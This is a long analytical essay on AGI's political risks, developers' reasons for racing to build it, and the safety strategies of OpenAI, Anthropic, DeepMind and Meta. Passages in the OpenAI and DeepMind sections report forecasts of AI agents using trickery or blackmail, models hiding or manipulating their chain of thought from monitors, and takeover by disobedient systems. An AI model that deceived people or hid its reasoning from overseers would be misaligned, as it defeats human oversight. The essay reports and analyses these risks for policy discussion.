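Some oil states have treated their people well. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which applies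 the oil-state argument to AI, describes most citizens of Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Eibl and Hertog found that credible threats of revolt pushed most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can always return to repression, and that a state with advanced AI could detect nearly every serious threat before it grew.

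Norway fits Drago and Laine's argument less easily. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, while the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, but nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions. The country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not.

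A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove much about institutions. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that the political curse may occur only in some places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Frankel's *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (2026) finds that the experience of Australia, Chile, Norway and the United States is also evidence against an economic version of the curse, in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing.

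These cases show that easy money does not automatically corrupt a government. They are much weaker evidence that a country would be safe after AGI, because no oil state has ever stopped needing people altogether. Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and civil servants. The case for the intelligence curse therefore depends mainly on its argument about incentives, which the oil states only partly illustrate. Norway does suggest that a country would do better to strengthen its institutions before the money arrives.

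### Losing influence without a coup

In Drago and Laine's account, some people still end up with power, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that nearly everyone could lose it, even if AI advanced gradually and no AI system plotted or disobeyed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people do the work in them. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will beat one that waits for a manager to approve each decision. A government that automates its administration and defence may pull ahead of rivals that do not. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but as people contribute less, their strikes, purchases and votes have less influence. Where a system already rewards harm, such as making products addictive, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

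Under this argument, one system would also fail to correct another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which leads to more automation. A government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. One proposed response to this danger is for governments to pass token taxes, which would tax AI, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. That may get the law passed, but a later government would still have to keep it.

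Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over the economy and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they live under a state that treats them as a nuisance.

### Whether a quiet loss of power is instability

A coup destabilises a country, but relative disempowerment could occur alongside low crime, rapid growth and regular elections. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people's formal authority could outlast their actual influence. They would call the loss permanent only if people also had no realistic way to regain that influence.

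This is also a useful test of stability. If voters can still reverse the automation of government when they dislike the results, the change is disruption. But if elections continue and can no longer alter what the government does, society has lost its means of correction and moved to a different order, even without violence. The slow route is therefore destabilising, though it may lead to a bad order that is extremely stable. Drago and Laine fear a permanently static society in which the families that owned capital when AGI arrived stay at the top.

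In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that the change would be quiet and criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and the professionals it displaces may be better placed to organise than weavers were. AI would also spread differently across countries, given the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from people reacting to AI that they expect but that does not yet exist.

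Kulveit and colleagues expect police and armies equipped with AI to predict and suppress revolts. Resistance would therefore have its best chance before governments automated their security forces. Jedlička is probably right that the middle of the process would be turbulent, but resistance could still fail, as it did for the machine-breakers.

### Ownership, elections and rival AI systems

People who owned shares in the companies that ran AI could live on the profits and vote at shareholders' meetings, as long as courts enforced their rights. Amodei suggests universal capital accounts as one way to spread the gains. Drago and Laine support wide ownership but doubt that governments would bring it about once labour had lost its value. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes large past reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly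 ever to peaceful political choice. They plan to build tools that keep people productive for longer, so that more people acquire capital before AI can replace them.

Elections are a stronger protection than the intelligence curse argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet American governments maintain Social Security and Medicare for them, at least partly because they vote. A population without jobs could demand the same. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians might come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means, which would leave voters with less influence. Pensioners are also protected by human police and judges, who would probably refuse to ignore an election, and this protection could weaken if machines replaced those officials.

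Competition among AI systems would help most against a coup. When several companies sell a capability, nobody has exclusive access to it, and open-weight models are not far behind commercial ones. Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that open models and falling costs make the market easier to enter, but that newcomers still depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing. Competition would do little against gradual disempowerment, because it is what pushes firms and states to replace people.

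Officials and citizens could also use AI to defend themselves. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Kulveit and colleagues likewise suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they warn that if people need one AI to check another, the check is only as reliable as the AI doing it. AI help is more useful while people can still understand its answers and stop using it.

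### When institutions are too slow

All these protections require institutions to act in time. Amodei compares politicians faced with AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could go from a toy to his "country of geniuses". He admits that acting early also has risks. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic feared that detailed laws would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers, so it mostly supported requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. By 2026 he thought policy was at least a year behind.

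American courts have also struggled to write rules for AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the effort has stalled over disputes about the burden on lawyers and even the definition of AI, and that officials are close to shelving it.

Some institutions may have suitable rules but too few staff to apply them. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he expects that a surge of drugs designed with AI will overload the system. Many other procedures limit demand by requiring effort, because few people will spend a weekend writing a complaint they do not care about. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 such procedures, including public comments on regulations, freedom of information requests and grant proposals.

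Demand has already risen sharply in some of them. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes a study in which Chris Schmitz examined 84 possible cases of such flooding in 11 jurisdictions. Complaints to the British housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold. In most cases, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then grew faster and faster. Schmitz does not claim to have shown that AI caused the increases, and some of the new complaints come from people with good claims who might otherwise have gone without help.

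A moderate rise in demand can overwhelm an office if it pushes demand above the office's capacity. Suppose an ombudsman can decide 3,000 cases a year. The office can keep up with 2,600 complaints a year, but at 7,000 its backlog grows by 4,000 a year, and after two years a new complainant must wait more than two and a half years.

Judges have begun to object to court filings written with AI. In September 2026, three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In November, another Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing documents for himself in his case after he allegedly flooded a trial court with them, many written with AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A judge in British Columbia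 warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Lawyer*).

Academic institutions have changed their rules more quickly. arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, has limited how many each person can submit, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted emergency submission rules for 2027. Such rules can restore some of the effort that AI has removed, for example by capping papers per author or asking authors to explain their work on video.

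So far this has been only a disruption, since courts still decide cases and researchers still publish papers. But a court can't refuse a legitimate claim as easily as a conference can refuse an extra paper, so public bodies that can't turn people away will need more staff, simpler procedures or AI of their own. If a court used AI to draft rulings and its judges came to approve most of them because they lacked time to read the files, it would clear its backlog by following the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

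## Why developers who fear AGI build it

Amodei expects AI to advance faster than Congress can act and fears that its makers could lose control of it, yet his company trains some of the most capable models in the world. People in his position usually argue that someone will build AGI soon, whatever any one developer does, and that the outcome depends on who builds it and how. They also argue that a developer at the frontier can influence safety research, regulation and rivals, and that this influence outweighs the harm an extra competitor does by making everyone hurry.

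The argument needs all four. If nobody else were going to build AGI, a developer who feared it could simply leave it alone.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, describes powerful AI as coming regardless and concludes that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier, according to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he supported talks with China but found it hard to imagine either China or the United States slowing down significantly.

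In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the claim as it applies to governments. They argue that no state is certain to race and that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers moved between rival laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Their description fits companies less well in late 2026, when Anthropic redacts evidence about its research to avoid helping competitors.

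The claim is also much stronger for one company than for all of them. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on, so Anthropic can truthfully say that AGI does not depend on it, and the other two can each say the same. But together the three could delay AGI, at least until Chinese developers caught up. The claim may excuse a company for taking part while there is no agreement to stop, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible.

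### Whether it matters who builds it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three possibilities. Safety may be easy, with existing techniques nearly enough. It may be hard but achievable with a great deal of work. Or it may be essentially impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic says that its work matters less if safety is easy, and that if safety is impossible, its job is to prove this and raise the alarm. The case for building therefore rests mainly on the possibility that safety is hard but achievable.

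A developer may not know which of these is true until late. Anthropic warns that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful AI exists. A company could therefore build such a system before discovering that it never should have.

Adherents of the extinction doctrine see little difference between a careful builder and a careless one. Katzke and Futerman warn that a superintelligence that could defeat every foreign army could also overpower its owner's fellow citizens, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Making AI do what its operators intend would prevent only one, a takeover by disobedient systems, and would leave misuse, preventive war, a cascade of failing institutions and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Those dangers call for laws and treaties, which take time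 to negotiate however good the technical research is.

### What a developer gains at the frontier

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on capable models. If future models are very dangerous, someone will also have to produce convincing evidence of the danger, and the company expects this to require large models.

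The other supposed benefit is influence over rivals. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still make money, and others then have to compete on safety. He gave two examples in the CFR interview. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy requiring stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and he said the others followed within months. Before that, it had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race.

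The policy is some evidence that rivals copy one another, though a company can copy a policy without following it when doing so becomes expensive. During the delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. This supports the claim that others will go ahead, but it also suggests that one company's restraint had little effect on its rivals.

A leader also needs a long enough lead to spend time on safety. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. With a gap that small, a leading developer that stopped for six months might lose its lead.

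Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can then stop. Competition makes stopping harder. It also leaves less time for the research, because if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent if a careful developer stays out of the AGI race. If the developer enters, it has a 25 per cent chance of leading, and its leadership would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Entering therefore raises that chance by a quarter of 20, or 5 points.

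But rivals may respond to its entry by taking less care over safety. If this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points whoever leads, the gain disappears. The chance is then 65 per cent if the careful developer leads and 45 per cent if it does not, which gives an average of 50 per cent when each case is weighted by its likelihood.

| Effect of entry on everyone's chance | Net effect of entering |
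|---|---|
| Rises by 5 points, because rivals copy good practice | +10 points |
| Falls by 2 points | +3 points |
| Falls by 5 points | 0 |
| Falls by 8 points | −3 points |

People can disagree about every number here, but the developer's effect on everyone else matters most. Its own carefulness helps only in the quarter of cases where it leads, whereas any extra haste it causes does damage in all of them, so one point of damage cancels four points of benefit from carefulness. The two sides disagree even on whether the developer's effect on others is good or bad. A successful race to the top would put the developer in the first row of the table, while its critics would put it in the last.

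Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up dangerous technology through its safety research. In an online discussion of that document, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front without being at the front. The commenter thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were nonetheless accelerating progress by racing each other. A later critic, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, then released models that did. If that is right, a developer cannot decide in advance how much it will add to the race, because commercial pressure may change its plans after it enters.

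### A model of the race

Nobody has measured how much one more competitor adds to the danger, but a well-known paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

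A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an additional risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

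*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more hostility both mean fewer precautions. A larger *µ* means more, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
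|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous in the AI race because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This counts against Kreps's hope that openness about AI progress would make the race safer.

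There are exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the danger. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

In the model, how much another team adds to the risk depends on how many are already racing. With *µ* = 2, full hostility and no knowledge of capabilities, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 60 per cent, but a tenth raises it only from 78 to 80. Few companies are at the frontier, so one more could raise the risk considerably.

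But all the teams in the model have the same preferences, so it leaves out the reason a careful developer gives for entering. In the five-team case with a 60 per cent risk, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If one careful team insisted on full safety and the others did not change, its chance of winning would fall to about 3 per cent. The worked example gave the careful developer both a 25 per cent chance of leading and a large safety advantage, which it could not have together in a race like this.

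Believers in a race to the top would reply that some safety work helps a company compete, because customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions. Delaying the release of a finished model by six months is less likely to help.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to take risks. The first result gives some support to the race to the top, since people who match a rival's recklessness may match its caution too. The second suggests that a careful company that overtakes a less careful one may push it to take more risks. Companies may behave differently from people playing a game, but they are under at least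 as much pressure to catch up.

### Two arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct their argument at governments, especially the US government. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing assume, using the same payoffs as the earlier example: 4 for a state that races alone, 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race and 0 for a state that holds back alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because reaching AGI first may not bring dominance.

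They stress that only the order of these numbers matters. But even after the changes, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

If racing would make the rival certain to race, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is better when that chance is above one in three. If the rival would behave the same either way, racing is at least as good as holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and international agreements could make a rival less likely to race, though they worry that deterrence might lead to war.

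Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* treats the dangers of racing (war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home) as successive obstacles that a state must get past to win. Losing control is most likely when AI improves very fast, but slower improvement would probably give rivals time to catch up. A state with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each danger would have only about a 51 per cent chance of surviving all three.

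A government might still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. They will hold back if an agreement can reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

Such an agreement might not need perfect inspections. Suppose, in an example similar to Katzke and Futerman's, that each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

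Inspectors would still have to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they expect such a project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. This looks doubtful in 2026, because companies use the largest data centres to train models for sale, and an inspector might be unable to tell a forbidden project from their next product.

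Neither paper quite refutes the argument for entering the race in order to be careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI sooner than others, and Anthropic could deny that this is its aim. But rivals respond to the models a company releases, whatever its motives, so a company can speed up a race without meaning to join it.

### Building, abstaining or seeking a ban

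People who fear AGI equally can make different decisions about building it because they disagree about whether one party's restraint would stop the others. Two recent models illustrate this.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar Tan (2025) assumes that the race is already under way, that the loser gets almost nothing and that a catastrophe would harm everyone. In a simplified version, deploying AGI has an 85 per cent chance of success, worth 1 to whoever deploys it first, and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone by *D*. The first to deploy can expect 0.85 − 0.15*D*, while a player who waits can expect −0.15*D*, because the rival deploys instead. Going first is better by 0.85 however large *D* is, so even the prospect of extinction does not deter either player. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or sharing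 the winner's gains with the loser.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, presents a model in which a state can reduce the danger by pausing. Two states each decide whether to race or pause, and racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. A state with a large lead may also pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

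Tan's assumptions fit a company that believes its rivals are about to deploy AGI, while those of Roussel and colleagues fit governments that still have time to agree. A developer who accepts Tan's assumptions may build AGI if its entry would add little to the danger, or abstain if it would add a lot. Someone who accepts Roussel and colleagues' assumptions has good reason to seek a ban.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signatories. Roussel and colleagues quote a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. This objection to one country stopping alone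 has much less force against a ban that binds both countries.

A developer can consistently build AGI while asking for rules that would slow everyone down, if it believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing. In January 2026 Amodei favoured limited rules and thought that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised him for in effect committing himself to the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By September, the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded Amodei that companies must slow down. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters would not deter developers. But Anthropic promised to take only one step in Amodei's plan alone, which was to admit outside evaluators, and he left limits on the speed of progress to be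 agreed with other companies and governments.

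## How the leading developers' strategies differ

Developers who fear AGI and build it anyway have different fears. Some worry most about AI that nobody can control, and others about a few people having complete control over it. The remedies can conflict. For example, keeping a powerful model private makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but also gives its owner an advantage that nobody else has.

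### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

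OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise to help a competitor build AGI first if that competitor is careful enough. OpenAI would judge this for itself, and the promise does not apply while OpenAI is ahead. The charter also commits the company to staying at the cutting edge, because OpenAI believes policy work alone would not give it enough influence.

OpenAI's second answer to instability, in place by 2023, was to release its models gradually. According to its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, using each model as it appears lets people learn what it does, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still low. If a company kept its work secret until it had AGI, society might have only one chance to get the transition right.

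Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One of his reasons was that unused computing power builds up during a delay. For example, if the largest available set of chips doubled in power every year, a developer that trained a new model each year could use twice as much computing power each time. If all developers stopped training for four years while chipmakers carried on, the next model could use sixteen times as much as the last, and society would face the whole jump at once.

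However, AI companies pay for many of those chips. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. A company that starts early to use up spare chips may also be funding a larger stock of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raises another objection. It argues that society's need for time to adapt is a good reason to release models in small steps, but not in quick succession. A developer should release one model, it says, and wait until people have adapted and safety researchers have learned all they can from it before releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February.

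OpenAI now says it showed "outsized caution" in 2019, when it temporarily withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It attributes this caution to having expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagreed, saying that OpenAI had already been releasing GPT-2 in stages. Even if the fears were misplaced, the delay did little harm, and nobody could be sure in advance that the model was safe.

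By 2026 Altman was emphasising a different danger, the concentration of power. In *Our principles*, he wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way (Altman, 2026). He wants to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Euronews (2026) quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and concluded that nobody should have the ring.

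In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They argue that societies are more resilient when many people hold power, and compare AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial only once there were seat belts, driving licences and traffic laws. But those protections took decades to develop, whereas Altman and Pachocki expect AI to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

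Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more alarmed when he writes alone. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he expects AI to increasingly drive its own development within a few years and fears that no one is prepared. He predicts that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will use bargaining, trickery or blackmail to get people to help them.

Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, which he describes as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics, but it gives this work priority. Pachocki thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections.

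For this plan to work, people must be able to check the automated researcher. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki admits that this is becoming less dependable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. They also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers often have to supervise those messages, which may teach a model to hide bad intentions. OpenAI might therefore come to depend on an automated safety researcher while losing the ability to tell whether that researcher is honest.

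Pachocki says OpenAI will stop scaling up its models "as needed", even if no other company stops. He does not specify what would trigger this, whereas the 2018 promise included an example of a trigger.

The 2018 promise is now in doubt. Euronews noted that Altman's April principles leave it out, though the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman gives no reason for the omission, even though he promises in the same text to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. He does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, but this is a much weaker commitment than giving up the race to help a competitor.

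OpenAI has also dropped a financial safeguard. In 2023 it capped shareholders' returns, partly so that it would not release something catastrophically dangerous in the hope of unlimited profit. Two years later Altman announced a move to ordinary shares, saying that the cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not now that there are many. His explanation addresses only the fear that one company will capture all the gains, not the risk of a reckless release, which competition increases. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

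### Anthropic

In January 2026, Amodei favoured limited rules, partly because he thought regulation could destroy economic value or make a problem worse. He considered voluntary action by companies a much easier choice.

By June he thought the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable, and he wanted binding rules. Anthropic proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The proposal would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

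Anthropic also wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. Amodei thinks a three-year lead in powerful AI could give a country an advantage like that of Second World War marines over medieval swordsmen. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines for making them, but deny both to adversaries. It would also share AI's benefits and help defend its members. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

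Controls on chip exports could give democracies more time to be careful. But in the model of preventive war, a government has more reason to attack if it expects to become much weaker. The offer of membership is meant to attract outsiders to the coalition, but it would reassure China's leaders only if they thought they could accept the conditions and stay in power. Anthropic accepted some cost for its position in 2025, when it stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership.

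Anthropic has weakened its promise to limit itself. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it would stop training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. In February 2026 it adopted a version that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new policy requires regular risk reports and keeps a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic is in the lead and considers the danger of catastrophe significant. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

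Amodei also objects that with a fixed list of requirements, a company may spend 95 per cent of its effort on ones that hardly matter and overlook the biggest risks. This is a fair criticism of long checklists, but it doesn't apply to a simple promise to stop.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety focused on preventing misuse and identifying dangerous abilities early. According to Fortune (2025), the company's researchers criticised Anthropic for giving comparatively little attention to rigorous training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for focusing too much on alignment research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the plan an "admirable effort" but said much more was needed.

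In September 2026 DeepMind launched an institute to publish essays about AGI. Its directors are Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the directors see hacking and biological threats as current concerns, and fear a loss of control over future systems that improve themselves. Today's AI still fails at some basic tasks, but they expect this to change soon.

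One of the DeepMind Institute's first essays argues that developers must keep models' chains of thought readable so that researchers can monitor them for scheming and deception. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore both rely on a safeguard that Pachocki says is weakening. But the institute describes its essays as conversation starters that do not represent Google's official view.

Manyika and Amodei differ on international politics. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes Manyika saying he does not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because people everywhere will use the technology. Amodei also wants his coalition to include the whole world eventually, but he would exclude adversaries at first.

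The institute has focused particularly on jobs and income. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption. They consider whether each would protect welfare, preserve people's agency and democratic power, work in different economic futures and be practical to introduce. A policy could therefore rate well for replacing lost income but poorly for leaving citizens dependent on the state, the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

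A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures and a range of futures, from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends introducing policies in phases, starting with those governments are least likely to regret. The main one is a negative income tax, under which people who earn less than a set amount receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it.

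Suppose the government pays half the difference between a person's earnings and $30,000. Someone who earns $20,000 receives $5,000. If AI reduces their pay to $10,000, they receive $10,000, and if they lose the job they receive $15,000. The government does not have to predict how much work AI will take over, because payments rise only when earnings fall. It still has to find the money, which will be difficult if most of its revenue comes from taxes on wages. The paper used software agents to evaluate the policies. No real economy runs without human labour, so nobody can check the agents' judgements, or those of economists, against one.

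The negative income tax would have an advantage if wages fell before employment did. Imas, who directs DeepMind's work on the economics of AGI, expects AI's effects to appear in wages first. Anthropic links much of its plan to unemployment, and would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance if the unemployment rate reached 10 per cent. That insurance would give nothing to people who kept their jobs on lower pay. Anthropic also proposes wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, but this would not cover someone whose current employer cut their pay.

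### Meta and the case for wide distribution

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has changed his account of what superintelligence will do. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he expected it to speed up existing trends rather than overturn society. He compared it to the machines that let far fewer farmers feed everyone, and expected people to spend the time saved on creativity, relationships and enjoying life.

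By August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg considered concentrated power the biggest risk from AI (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). In the essay, "The Future is for Everyone", he proposed distributing superintelligence widely to "give every person the ability to direct it" (quoted in *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, Washington Examiner, 2026). He also wanted the United States to compete with China and prevent "government tyranny" over AI (*Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, TechCentral.ie, 2026).

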